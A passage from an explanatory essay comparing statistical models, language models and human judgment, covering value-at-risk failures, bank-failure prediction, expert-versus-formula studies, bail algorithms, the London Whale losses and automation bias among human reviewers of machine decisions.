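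The formula has no input for broken legs because they are very rare in the data. Its designer could add one, but most facts that would keep a man at home are too rare for anyone to estimate their weights. If the restaurant owner has just sold the kitchen equipment, the sale explains the cash, but the bank's transaction data has no column for it.

### Value-at-risk in August 2007

Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Banks have used it to measure their trading risk and work out how much capital to hold against that risk.

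Suppose a $100 million portfolio has daily gains and losses that average zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of $1 million. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the portfolio should lose more than 2.33 standard deviations, or $2.33 million, on 1% of trading days, which is two or three days a year. That $2.33 million is its one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level.

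In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". One of its main hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. For the example portfolio, a 25-standard-deviation daily loss would be $25 million, almost eleven times the value-at-risk. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often losses of various sizes should occur under a normal distribution, assuming 250 trading days a year.

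| Loss, in standard deviations | Expected about once in |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44 trading days |
| 3 | 741 trading days |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, collapsed in 1998, and its partners blamed a ten-standard-deviation event. Under the bell curve, such an event would not be expected even once in the roughly 14 billion years the universe has existed. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that a wrong model is a better explanation than bad luck, even for someone who had only slightly doubted the bell curve. Under one fat-tailed distribution, which makes extreme losses much more likely, a loss that large has a 1 in 203 chance. Someone who had given that distribution only a one-in-a-million chance of being right should, after seeing the loss, favour it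 over the bell curve by hundreds of trillions to one.

Dowd and colleagues had dismissed fat tails in a footnote, arguing that a 25-standard-deviation loss would be practically impossible even if it were 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely. That is true of some distributions, but under the one in the 1998 example, a loss of 25 units occurs about once in 1,250 trading days, or every five years. That distribution is an extreme choice, and its standard deviation is infinite, so its units are not quite the same as standard deviations. Still, it shows how much the estimated frequency of such a loss depends on an assumption about days that hardly ever occur.

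Alternatively, the standard deviation itself may have been wrong. MSCI, a risk-model vendor, describes a kind of model that measures each day's return in standard deviations, based on the volatility the model forecast. If a model fitted to calm months forecasts a standard deviation of $1 million when the true figure has risen to $5 million, it will count a $25 million loss as 25 standard deviations instead of five. That would explain part of what Goldman saw, though a five-standard-deviation loss should still occur only once in 14,000 years. *WARNING* (2010) used the previous year's volatility and put the three-day loss of a leveraged share-trading strategy that August at seven standard deviations.

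A bell curve underestimates the risk of a crash even when it is fitted to data that include one. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fitted a bell curve to 2,013 daily returns on the Dow Jones index, including those of 2020. The curve put the probability of a fall of more than 10% in a day at about 1.5 in 10¹⁷, although the data contained a fall of 13.8%. Widening the curve for safety doesn't help much either, as the forum post *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty in the model* points out. Its example is the crash of October 1987, reportedly a 20-standard-deviation event. Even with the standard deviation tripled, a fall that large would be expected only once in 300 million years.

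Even with the right curve, value-at-risk leaves out how bad the worst days are. A portfolio that sells insurance against a market crash might make a small profit on 499 days out of 500 and lose $60 million on the other. The crash has a 0.2% chance of happening on any given day, which is below the 1% cut-off, so the 99% value-at-risk shows no loss. A trader with a value-at-risk limit could hold a great deal of this portfolio.

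A fund can also learn little from past prices about who else owns the same assets. When many funds hold similar positions and one has to sell, its sales lower the value of what the others hold, and they may have to sell too. A fund can calculate its own volatility correctly and still miss this danger. Long-Term Capital Management had imitators with similar trades and the same risk methods, and many of them failed along with it.

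### Simple rules against complex ones

In their 2012 speech "The Dog and the Frisbee", Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England suggested to a meeting of central bankers that a crude measure might predict better than a complicated model based on a short record. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing the physics of flight, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

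Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, compared two measures of a bank's strength. The leverage ratio is the bank's capital divided by its total assets, with every asset counted equally. The risk-weighted ratio weights each asset by its estimated riskiness. Among about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Their leverage ratios had been significantly lower than the survivors', by 1.2 percentage points on average, but their risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly.

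The result reversed among some 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure in this sample, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. US banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets, as Goodhart's law would suggest, because the leverage ratio does not distinguish these from safer ones. Alternatively, risk may be easier to measure at a small bank.

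They then tried to predict which of the US banks would fail, using a model that combined five indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted it to 100 banks, it did worse on the rest than any single indicator, and worse than giving every bank the same average probability. With 1,000 banks, it did better than the average probability but still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

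The reason lies in how prediction errors arise:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A model's prediction error comes from bias, when the model is too crude to fit the true pattern; variance, when it is so flexible that its estimates change a lot from one sample to the next; and noise, which no model can predict. A more complex model usually has less bias and more variance, and when data are scarce the added variance can outweigh the reduction in bias. Haldane and Madouros tested this in an artificial market where they knew the correct model. Estimating that model required more than 100,000 days of data, or 400 years, to outperform a much simpler one. A large bank's trading models can have several million estimated parameters, and may be estimated from less than five years of data.

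Aikman and colleagues studied the same question using 116 large banks, 42 of which they classed as failures. Their study is not an independent check on the speech, which had drawn on early results from two of the same researchers and concerned the same crisis. They found that a leverage ratio below 4.15% was the best single warning sign. It flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived. They also built a decision tree from four yes-or-no questions about leverage, capital at market prices, borrowing from other institutions and the ratio of loans to deposits. The tree flagged 82% of the failures and 50% of the survivors. At those rates, the tree would catch about three more failures among the 116 banks than the leverage ratio alone, but would also raise about eleven more false alarms.

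These figures overstate how well both methods perform, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same banks they tested them on. When they held back 30% of the banks for testing, decision trees and a standard regression performed about equally well. The regression beat the tree that an algorithm built from all four indicators, but tended to do worse than the tree when they dropped one indicator. The evidence therefore better supports using simple rules alongside complex ones than using them instead.

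The tree also missed the risk at Wachovia, a large US bank. It gave Wachovia a green flag because the bank had a leverage ratio of 5.6% and passed the loan-to-deposit test. None of the tree's four questions covered subprime mortgages, and Wachovia's large holdings of them contributed to its downfall.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, tested regulatory measures singly and in combination on global banks' pre-crisis figures. In a summary of that work, Buckmann and colleagues say the results generally favour a small set of different measures. Such a set would also be harder to game, since a bank that buys more risky assets to get around a leverage limit would then fail a risk-weighted test.

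### Reliability in current language models

Language models can read a case file in ordinary prose, so nobody has to create a field in advance for an unusual fact such as a broken leg. But they can also answer an easy question correctly and then get it wrong when someone asks again or changes a detail.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had three close variants, making 544 questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if a model got all four versions right on all four tries, or 16 out of 16, those five averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

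If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only about 61% of the sets would get through 16 tries without an error. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. A bank that ran such a case twice would find that the answers agreed. Asking a different company's model may not help either, since in one set 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

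Kelly and colleagues picked questions that earlier models had failed, so the percentages are not error rates for everyday work. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, which matters for scanned payslips and photographed identity documents but much less for typed text. About 8% of the wrong answers are more relevant to judgment. In these, the model gave the solution to a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the question's writers had changed. In a compliance case, the file would mention a detail such as a broken leg, but the model's answer would ignore it.

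### What better models would fix

One could reply that much of this evidence comes from bad models. A bank can replace the bell curve, and it can report the average loss beyond the value-at-risk cut-off alongside the cut-off itself. A question about subprime mortgages would have made the tree more likely to classify Wachovia correctly. Lenders can learn about the outcomes they never see by approving a few randomly chosen applicants they would normally refuse, and banks can do so by investigating a random sample of customers without alerts. Language models are also improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 50% on the 16-try test in version 5.1 and 74% in version 5.2.

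The reply is right about those faults, but some limits would remain even with better models. Data cannot include a new kind of crisis before it first happens. *WARNING* argues that even infinite data could not reduce this uncertainty below a certain level, because markets and the economy keep changing. Some of that change is a response to the models. Launderers, for example, learn what sets off a filter, and a better filter gives them more reason to adapt. Random investigations would reveal more launderers, but the bank would still rely on its investigators' opinion of who is one, since it seldom learns the truth. The choice of reference class is also partly a question of fairness. Data may show that customers from a certain neighbourhood are riskier on average, but cannot show whether a bank should hold that against one of them.

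Human reviewers have most of the same limits. Haldane and Madouros observe that a full financial cycle lasts 20 to 30 years and that a systemic crisis may come only once or twice a century, while risk managers and bank supervisors typically have less than one cycle's experience. They still recommend fewer, more experienced supervisors with more room for judgment, but admit that such people are hard to find. They did not test whether supervisors' judgment predicted failures better than the ratios did. An analyst at a bank learns from the same filtered cases as the model, and probably compares the restaurant owner with the few similar customers who come to mind.

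People have a better chance of catching the broken leg, because they can recognise a decisive fact that nobody anticipated and can phone the customer to look for one. But a reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it cannot discover a fact missing from that data. People also make different mistakes from models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in images, where the models were weak. So a person might catch errors that a second model would repeat. People were not more accurate overall, though. Individual raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, on one try and without tools.

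## How reliable human judgment is on its own

Adding people to an automated process helps only if they judge cases well. Psychologists were testing experts' judgment long before anyone could compare it with a language model's.

### Experts against formulas

Paul Meehl, who devised the broken-leg example, also gathered the first large body of evidence against relying on experts. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks about the facts and forms an opinion, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them and gives the same answer whoever applies it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists, with outcomes ranging from academic success to reoffending. The formulas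 were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information the experts had.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman describes a typical study in which counsellors predicted the grades of first-year university students after interviewing each of them for 45 minutes. The counsellors also had the students' school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

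In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 such studies in *Science*. They argued that a fair comparison must give the experts and the formula the same facts and test the formula on new cases. In almost every study, the formula equalled or beat the experts. One of their examples came from Lewis Goldberg, who had asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg's rule added three of the scores, subtracted two others and called the patient psychotic if the result was 45 or more. Across 861 patients, the rule was right 70% of the time. The clinicians averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

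The largest of these reviews, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Kahneman and Klein counted 63 studies in which the formula did better, eight in which the experts did, and 65 that showed no difference. Formulas therefore seldom do worse than experts, though they don't usually beat them by a wide margin. They also cost much less to run. Most of the studies came from psychology and medicine, and a bank's analysts may do better or worse than a clinical psychologist.

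### Why simple formulas win

Goldberg's study also suggests that inconsistency makes clinicians less accurate. He used regression to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each of the 11 scores, then used the resulting model to judge new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Each model used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's own weights the same way every time, while the clinician might give a score a lot of weight on Monday and hardly any on Thursday.

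Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula that gives every relevant factor equal weight often predicts about as well as one with carefully fitted weights, and better than experts do. Most of a formula's advantage over experts therefore comes from consistency, which anyone can achieve by applying a simple formula by hand.

Formulas also ignore any information they don't include. This is a weakness when the missing fact is a broken leg, but most of what an expert notices about a person has little to do with the outcome. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training by watching them in field tests and talking to them. He felt that he knew each one and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments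 had almost no predictive value, yet the feeling persisted, which he called the illusion of validity.

### Bias and noise

A person's errors can lean in one direction or scatter in all of them. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, call the average lean bias. Anchoring is one cause of it. People who have just considered whether the average German car costs more than $100,000 go on to give much higher estimates than people who considered $30,000. Noise is the unwanted scatter among judgments that ought to be the same. (In the earlier formula for a model's prediction error, this scatter corresponds to the variance, not to the noise.)

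Bias and noise add up in a simple way if one squares each error and takes the average:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose five claims adjusters estimate the cost of an insurance claim that will come to $10,000. Their estimates, in thousands of dollars, are 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. The average is 12, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. The estimates differ from their average by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the mean of the squared differences, which is noise squared, is 8. The errors against the true cost are −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the mean squared error is 12, the sum of 4 and 8. If everyone lowered their estimate by $2,000, the bias would vanish and the mean squared error would fall to 8. If they all estimated $12,000 instead, the noise would vanish and the mean squared error would fall to 4, although every estimate would still be $2,000 too high.

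Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein measured noise, the variation in judgments of the same case, at a large insurance company. Executives wrote realistic cases, and underwriters, the staff who set the price of a policy, priced the same ones independently. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their two prices by the average of the two. The executives had expected a difference of about 10%, but the median was 55%, as when one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another asks for $16,700. The errors do not cancel out over many customers, because the company loses business when the price is too high and money when it is too low. One senior executive estimated the annual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

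Noise also shows up in courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though the courts had assigned the cases at random.

Such an audit is useful for compliance because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. A bank seldom learns whether a customer it reported was guilty, but it could give the restaurant owner's file to 20 of its analysts. If 11 would report the owner and nine would not, the outcome depends largely on which analyst opens the file. The audit would not show which group was right. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence that the analysts were right, because they could all share a bias, such as reporting everything that looks slightly odd.

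### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared these decisions in New York City with the predictions of an algorithm made up of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Bail suits this comparison because the judge is supposed to consider what the defendant will do before trial, mainly whether they will return to court. At sentencing, a judge must also weigh punishment and deterrence, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast might reflect those aims instead.

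The main difficulty was that nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, just as lenders don't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem. It would be risky to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something in the courtroom that the record doesn't show.

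Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this by using the differences between judges. Cases were assigned more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researchers can compare their records without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed their court dates, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

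The method does not cover the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. The researchers had to estimate outcomes for them, and they repeated the calculation under different assumptions about how much the judges had seen that was not in the data.

In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime, which mostly meant failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest.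 A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, just as Goldberg's models had done better than the clinicians he studied.

These gains are simulated, and later work has made them look less certain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Ashesh Rambachan that used the same data but assumed less about judges' goals. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes, and that an algorithm would improve on their decisions where they made those mistakes. Whether the algorithm should replace all the judges' decisions depended on how one weighs a needless jailing against a missed court date.

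*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a less favourable result for algorithms from a randomised trial of a risk score in a different court. Replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions worse, mainly because the score was unnecessarily harsh and would have imposed cash bail on more people who were no danger. The score comes from a checklist of nine factors, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on a very large number of cases from the city where they tested it. A language model from that time also did worse than the judge, though current ones might do better. To find out whether software would outperform its own staff, a court or bank therefore has to test the particular software it would use.

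### The London Whale

Unlike bail judges, who don't profit from releasing the wrong person, people in a bank often have to judge risks that they or their colleagues are paid to take. JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show what can happen as a result. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made such large bets on credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts) that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. The bets lost at least $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee published its findings on the losses in 2013 as *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

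The bank's managers had plenty of warning from its risk measures. Between January and April 2012, the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. Managers mostly raised the limits, disputed the measures or let the breaches continue. In January the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit, and the bank temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month it adopted a new value-at-risk model for the office, which halved the reported figure from $132 million to $66 million. The change didn't make the positions any safer, and the traders kept adding to them.

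JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that relied on someone copying in figures by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. Since the sum is twice the average, this halved the result and made prices look less volatile than they were. Someone would probably have checked the arithmetic if the result had shown more risk. Another measure, which estimated how much the portfolio might lose in a very bad year, reached $6.3 billion in early March. A risk officer dismissed that figure as "garbage", but it proved almost exactly right.

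More human judgment of this kind would not have helped, because the people involved used their judgment to explain the warnings away. Some of them did see the danger, though. According to the subcommittee, the trader told his manager in January that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". He judged the danger correctly at that point, but the office carried on.

### When expertise can be trusted

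Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition served them well. They wrote their 2009 article to find out where they disagreed, and were surprised to agree on most points.

The fire commanders Klein studied rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. In another study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, so researchers questioned them about particular babies and listed the signs they had used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

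Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition is recognition, and that it develops only when a situation contains signs that reliably indicate what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Sick babies show early symptoms, and a nurse soon finds out whether a baby was ill. A stock trader has no such signs, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it.

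Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to get typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of their judgment, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgment feel the same. Experts can also be skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but do much worse with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein thought that algorithms should replace loan officers altogether for personal loans. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, so a formula has a large advantage because it uses them consistently.

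Analysts who review money laundering alerts see thousands of cases but, like auditors looking for fraud, hardly ever find out whether they were right about a customer. The feedback they get quickly is a supervisor's or examiner's opinion of how well they wrote up the case. After twenty years, an analyst could be very good at writing files that pass review without having become any better at spotting launderers.

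Formulas also need certain conditions to work well. Kahneman and Klein list a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases, confidence that the formula uses the right facts, and a low chance that the world will change and make the formula obsolete. Decisions about a payment method that launched last month meet hardly any of these conditions. An expert's intuition is not necessarily reliable there either, since the expert has had no chance to learn. Someone still has to decide, and a person can at least ask for more information or choose a precaution that is easy to reverse.

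### Rules of thumb and unrecorded facts

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends human thinking on different grounds, arguing that when the future is uncertain, people do well to use simple rules and ignore much of the information, for the same reason that a crude model can beat a complex one fitted to too little data. *Psychological AI* applies this idea to predicting whether defendants will turn up at court. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables. A simpler method selects a few predictors, fits a regression and rounds the weights, because giving up some precision can improve the prediction.

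Gigerenzer also points out that COMPAS is no more accurate than untrained people recruited online. The evidence comes from an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, which *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) summarises. They showed each of 400 people short descriptions of 50 real defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. However, they learned after each answer whether it was correct, which a judge never does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people did considerably worse in studies without that feedback. The participants also saw only a few relevant facts, while a judge has to deal with police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner.

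Judges seem to use simple rules. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a two-factor rule best accounted for the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. In another study, judges said they considered many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Following the prosecutor is quick, but the resulting decisions are only as good as the recommendations. If a two-factor rule works well, someone can write it down and software will follow it more consistently than a person, which weakens Gigerenzer's argument as a reason for restoring human judgment.

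People can use facts that no one has recorded, an advantage that is harder for software to match. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a judge who sees that a defendant is remorseful or has a gang tattoo, details that a risk score leaves out. But the judge also sees much that is irrelevant, and may not know which details matter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so for most of them the extra information did not make up for the extra mistakes.

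### Preferring people anyway

Many people would still rather have a person decide. The law review article *Robophobia* (Woods, 2022) argues that this preference is often a harmful bias against machines. It cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the machine was more effective, and were willing to pay significantly more for one. People see doctors who use computerised aids as less competent, although statistical models reliably outperform doctors' intuition. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut the programme down. Human drivers killed about a thousand people on the state's roads that year, but he announced no special policy change in response.

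Woods thinks a machine should be judged by whether it does the job better than the existing method, not by whether it is perfect. Some of his comparisons are weaker than they look. For example, he cites Tesla's figures of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driving software switched on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for US driving in general. But a person was supervising the software, and drivers mostly used it on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway, so the figures don't measure how well the software drives alone.

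He also concedes that badly designed algorithms can make discrimination worse, that people sometimes trust machines too much, and that some patients may reasonably value the warmth of a human doctor. People can also want a human to decide without believing that the human is more accurate. For example, someone who has lost a bank account may want to be able to argue with the person who closed it, as Pasquale's case for giving people reasons would suggest.

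His test is demanding for both software and its critics. Robodebt would have failed it, because staff who obtained a person's actual pay records had produced better answers than the averaging that replaced them. A bank would struggle to apply the test to anti-money-laundering alerts, because it has so few confirmed outcomes.

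## How people behave when they review machine decisions

Unlike a clinician or judge working alone, a person who reviews a machine's decision starts with an answer already on the screen. The reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a correct one. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Suppose a bank's software closes 1,000 alerts, 50 of them wrongly, and an analyst reopens 20 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. The analyst's catch rate is 40% and the false-override rate is 10%.

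Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do the checking that such policies require. Researchers have found several causes that can lead to the same mistake, but a measure that helps with one may do nothing about another.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Much of the early research was about cockpits. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were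 always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction another six times.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was in front of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Warning people that a system makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

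The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

Missing the events that the machine did not announce is a sign of complacency, where people check less because they expect the machine to alert them. Following a wrong instruction is automation bias in the narrower sense, which means accepting an output without looking for evidence against it, or despite having such evidence. Skitka used "automation bias" for both. In a bank, complacency would mostly affect customers the filter never flags, while automation bias would mostly affect customers for whom the software has already produced a conclusion.

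Professionals can become complacent too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a study in which ten readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many errors in the test, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening.

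People may also believe they have checked a machine's decision when they have not. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that they were likely to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared. A compliance analyst could make the same mistake, sincerely noting that the account history supported the software's conclusion when it did not.

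### Anchoring on a suggestion

In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez also reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

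| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a hospital.

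It also doesn't show how the suggestions misled the radiologists. Some may have deferred to a system they trusted, while others may have anchored on its rating and adjusted too little. Both can lead to the same wrong category, but on a finer scale, anchoring should pull people only part of the way towards the suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used such a scale. Nine readers rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The inexperienced readers' ratings shifted across the whole scale, which fits anchoring, though simple doubt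 could have the same effect.

A bank analyst who sees a risk score of 85 out of 100 before opening a file may be in a similar position. The same ten cash deposits can look like a busy fortnight at a restaurant or like structuring, and a high score may lead the analyst to consider structuring first.

### Boredom, rare errors and fading skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a contradiction in how engineers automated factories and aircraft. They replaced human operators because people are unreliable, but relied on them to take over when the machine failed and to monitor it until then, even though people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works.

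Reviewers miss errors partly because their attention fades. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth, who was studying why British radar operators missed submarines, asked people to watch a pointer moving around a blank clock face in regular steps. Now and then it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Complacency cannot explain this, because they had no automated aid to rely on. Rest breaks might help a tired reviewer, but not one who trusts the software too much.

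Even reviewers who aren't tired can easily miss rare errors. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. At the community bank where nine of about 7,000 alerts led to a report, an analyst who assumed each alert was harmless would nearly always have agreed with the bank's eventual decision.

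Bainbridge also worried that operators would lack the skill to take over from automation. They step in when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running, but automation has removed the practice that would maintain that skill. She observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

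The most direct recent evidence that Sánchez found comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. The study examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before their centres adopted an AI detection aid and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before adoption and 22.4% after. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences between them could explain some of the fall. The study also doesn't show whether a loss of skill would last.

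Banks that use AI agents to research alerts could run into the problem Bainbridge described. Their senior analysts learned to recognise false explanations by investigating hundreds of customers themselves. A new analyst who only approves the agent's write-ups may never learn that skill, and would then be poor at judging whether the agent was right.

### Advice that suits the reviewer

People also look less critically at advice that agrees with what they already believe, a mechanism called selective acceptance. In experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

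The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They ran the second test shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert.

In the experiment *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers trusted and followed a mock predictive policing system when it agreed with their professional judgment. Explaining the recommendation did not change their trust. An officer who behaves this way will catch an error that conflicts with their experience but will probably miss one they would have made themselves.

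The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger test of whether reviewers would resist a discriminatory system, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first recruited 528 people to play job and loan applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a borrowed sum to return. The researchers then trained models on the results to predict how well an applicant would do. "Fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while "generic" models used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

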